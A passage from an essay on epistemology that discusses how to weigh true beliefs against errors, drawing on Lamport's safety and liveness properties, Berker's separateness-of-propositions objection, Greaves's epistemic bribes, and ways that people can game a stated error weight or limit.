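If 2 is enough, a person may believe three, four or five of the claims. The fifth has an expected value of −0.2, and the rule that includes it passes only because of the value of the other four. Pils accepts that a belief can be justified relative to one acceptable set of rules and unjustified relative to another, but here the fifth belief is justified because of the value of beliefs about other matters.

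### Nothing bad, and eventually something good

Computer scientists often avoid trading by requiring two things at once. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety* properties (nothing bad ever happens) from *liveness* properties (something good eventually happens). Suppose a program controls the signals on a single-track railway. "Two trains are never on the track together" is a safety property, and "every waiting train eventually gets through" is a liveness property. A program that keeps every signal red forever meets the first but fails the second.

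In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave a precise definition of liveness. They treated a property as a set of permitted infinite histories. A history that breaks a safety property does so by some definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property can still be met after any beginning, however bad. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

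On these definitions, an idle program meets a safety property if only the program's own actions can cause the bad events. It can fail other safety properties. "No train waits more than ten minutes" is a safety property, because a breach is final once ten minutes have passed, and the program that keeps the signals red breaks it. Deadlines are also useful because liveness alone is a weak requirement. A controller that lets each train through after a century meets it, and so does a person who puts off forming an opinion until late in life.

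The pairing needs no exchange rate, but only because it requires complete success at both goals. An engineer can design signals that meet both requirements as long as the equipment works, but an inquirer can't promise that she will answer every question and never be wrong. Once mistakes are unavoidable, she has to decide how many to accept, which again means choosing a weight or a limit.

### Berker's objection

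Selim Berker thinks beliefs should not be justified by trading at all. He argues against what he calls epistemic teleology, the view that what people ought to believe depends on what promotes epistemic value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes a similar view, on which the epistemic good comes before the epistemic right.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, adapts his main case from the philosophers Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he doesn't. She needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is too bad a liar to fake belief. If she came to believe in God, she would get the grant, and her research would let her form many important true beliefs and correct many false ones. Although one false belief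 would lead to hundreds of true ones, Berker expects nearly everyone to agree that this would not justify her in believing in God.

Berker concludes that whether a belief is justified never depends on what it does for beliefs about other matters. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores the separateness of persons when it permits harming one person to benefit others. Berker similarly accuses teleologists of ignoring the separateness of propositions. He allows that some trades between people may be right but regards the separateness of propositions as "nonnegotiable."

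Teleologists could reply that only a person's current beliefs should count, which excludes the scientist's future discoveries. Berker answers with a man who concludes from picking petals off a daisy that a woman loves him. The man observes his own mind very well, so he immediately forms many true beliefs about what he believes and how he came to believe it. If he forms ten such beliefs about his belief that she loves him, ten about each of those, and ten more about each of those, he gains 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 truths, but his belief about the woman is still unjustified.

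Judging the method instead of the belief doesn't help either. Suppose someone concludes that every whole number she considers is not prime. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so she is right about 83 per cent of those numbers, and her accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the range grows. She is like the forecaster who never predicts a tornado. Berker points out that a theory that approves beliefs formed by sufficiently reliable methods would approve her belief that 7 is not prime. The theory's defenders could describe her method more narrowly, but he thinks he could construct a similar case for any description they chose.

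A further case, a paradox of three equally convincing claims, is less persuasive. A person knows that exactly one claim is false but can't tell which, so she gives up and believes all three. Berker says she has accepted one falsehood for the sake of two truths. But each claim has a probability of two thirds on her evidence, and if *R* and *W* are equal, that is enough to justify believing each one separately. If an error is more than twice as bad as a truth is good, she should suspend judgement on all three. Berker says one could then add more claims to the paradox, but adding claims also makes each one more probable. With *n* claims, believing them all has a positive value exactly when each claim's probability is above the threshold for belief, so no claim depends on the others for its support.

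The belief threshold doesn't justify the beliefs of the scientist or the man with the daisy if it is applied to one claim at a time. As the scientist sees it, the evidence for God's existence is well below any reasonable threshold, and the grant doesn't change that. Berker objects that a theory that judges each belief only by whether it is true would count every true belief as justified, and that its talk of goals would add nothing. Using probability instead of truth answers the first objection. The second has some force, since *R* and *W* then only determine how much evidence a belief needs.

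Berker's own suggestions do not remove the trivial solution. He mentions evidentialism and the philosopher John Broome's requirement that nobody believe both a claim and its negation. A person with no beliefs complies with both, as she did with Clifford's rule. To criticise her, Berker would have to say that people should sometimes form the beliefs their evidence supports, and then specify which ones.

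### Bribes for the truth

In the same year, the philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a similar problem for degrees of belief. In one of her cases, a man is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence *x* that he will succeed. His expected quadratic penalty is *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero if he is certain of success or of failure. Either certainty would be accurate once he held it, so adopting one involves no trade.

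Another of her cases does involve one. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, they will come out only if a fair die lands on an even number. The quadratic penalties are:

| Emily's credence in the child she can see | Penalty for that credence | Best total for the other ten | Total |
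|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

Emily can be certain and right about ten other children if she denies what she can see. Denying it would improve her overall score, but she would seem plainly irrational. The unsigned *Counterfactualism Handout* reports that many philosophers worry about such "epistemic bribes", in which someone believes an obvious falsehood because doing so would lead to enough true beliefs.

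Pettigrew contributed to this debate in *Making Things Right*, his chapter in the 2018 collection *Epistemic Consequentialism*. Anyone who evaluates credences by their accuracy, as he does, can either accept the bribe or find a reason not to count its effects.

The philosopher Daniel Singer takes the first course. According to a review of his book, *Daniel J Singer, Right Belief and True Belief*, he tries to show why accepting a bribe seems wrong even though it isn't. What people believe hardly ever affects whether other claims are true, so they get used to treating a belief as right if it is true. This habit works in almost every real case but misleads them in imaginary ones. Singer also borrows from ethics the idea of a sophisticated consequentialist, who gets better results by not calculating consequences every time. A scientist who always followed her evidence might well learn more over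 her lifetime than one who looked out for bribes.

This explains why people should generally refuse bribes, but it doesn't show that refusing is a mistake in Emily's case. An evidentialist can explain more simply that her belief seems irrational because she can see the child.

The second course is to compare credences only by how accurately they describe the world, ignoring how adopting them would change it. Whatever the ten children do, a credence of 1 that the visible child is there is more accurate than a credence of 0. This gives the right answer for Emily, but it gives up the idea that she should produce as much accuracy as she can. Some philosophers would welcome that. Sylvan, in *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, notes that people can explain a belief's status by its good consequences and still understand goodness itself in terms of duty. Similarly, someone may value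 honesty without thinking that she should tell one lie to prevent two.

Berker's objection concerns what justifies a belief, so it doesn't apply to most of the trades in forecasting and examinations. Issuing a tornado warning or answering an exam question is an action, and nobody has to believe a falsehood to do it. A university may also neglect one subject to learn more about another. The scientist herself could have a good reason to try to become religious, perhaps by spending time with believers, even if the resulting belief was unjustified.

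### When the values have no common measure

Someone could also object that truth and freedom from error are different goods, and that no amount of one equals a given amount of the other. Berker notes that if some values are incomparable, a theory may be unable to rank every pair of options.

An incomplete ranking can still be useful. Suppose people agree only that a false belief is between two and five times as bad as a true one is good. The belief threshold is then between 0.67 and 0.83. Of the six claims, a person should believe those at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 and shouldn't believe the one at 0.60. Only the claims at 0.80 and 0.70 remain undecided, and reasonable people may differ about those.

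If the two values were completely incomparable, however, there would be no argument left against believing nothing, since no risky set of beliefs could be better on both counts. Almost everyone would accept a tiny risk of a trivial error to learn something important, and that judgement already compares the two values. People's choices usually narrow the range of possible weightings further. Someone who believes a claim at 0.80 but not one at 0.70 is acting as if an error is between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a truth is good, though this doesn't show that she ought to weigh them that way.

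### Gaming a stated weight

People who know the weight or the limit can also try to exploit it. An exam candidate who leaves out doubtful answers because errors lose marks is doing what the examiner intended, but problems arise when people can change what is counted. Suppose an encyclopedia may have errors in at most 5 per cent of its articles, and 200 of its 1,000 articles contain errors. Its editors can meet the limit without correcting anything by adding 3,000 short articles on facts that nobody could get wrong, which lowers the error rate from 20 to 5 per cent.

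A weighted sum has the same weakness, because enough trivial truths can make up for any number of errors. The best protection is to have someone else choose the questions, because extra truths then add nothing to the score. Keeping the weight secret is a poor alternative, because honest people need to know it to decide when to answer, and people who take the test repeatedly may work it out from their results.

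The person who sets the weight can also cheat. Large beats Brief when it takes fewer than 10 accurate articles to offset an inaccurate one, so the publisher of Large could announce a weight of 5 and the publisher of Brief a weight of 15, and each could advertise a win. A school can prevent this by fixing the weight before it sees the figures. If it can't agree on one, reviewers can publish the figures, or the whole curve of error against coverage, and let readers choose their own weights.
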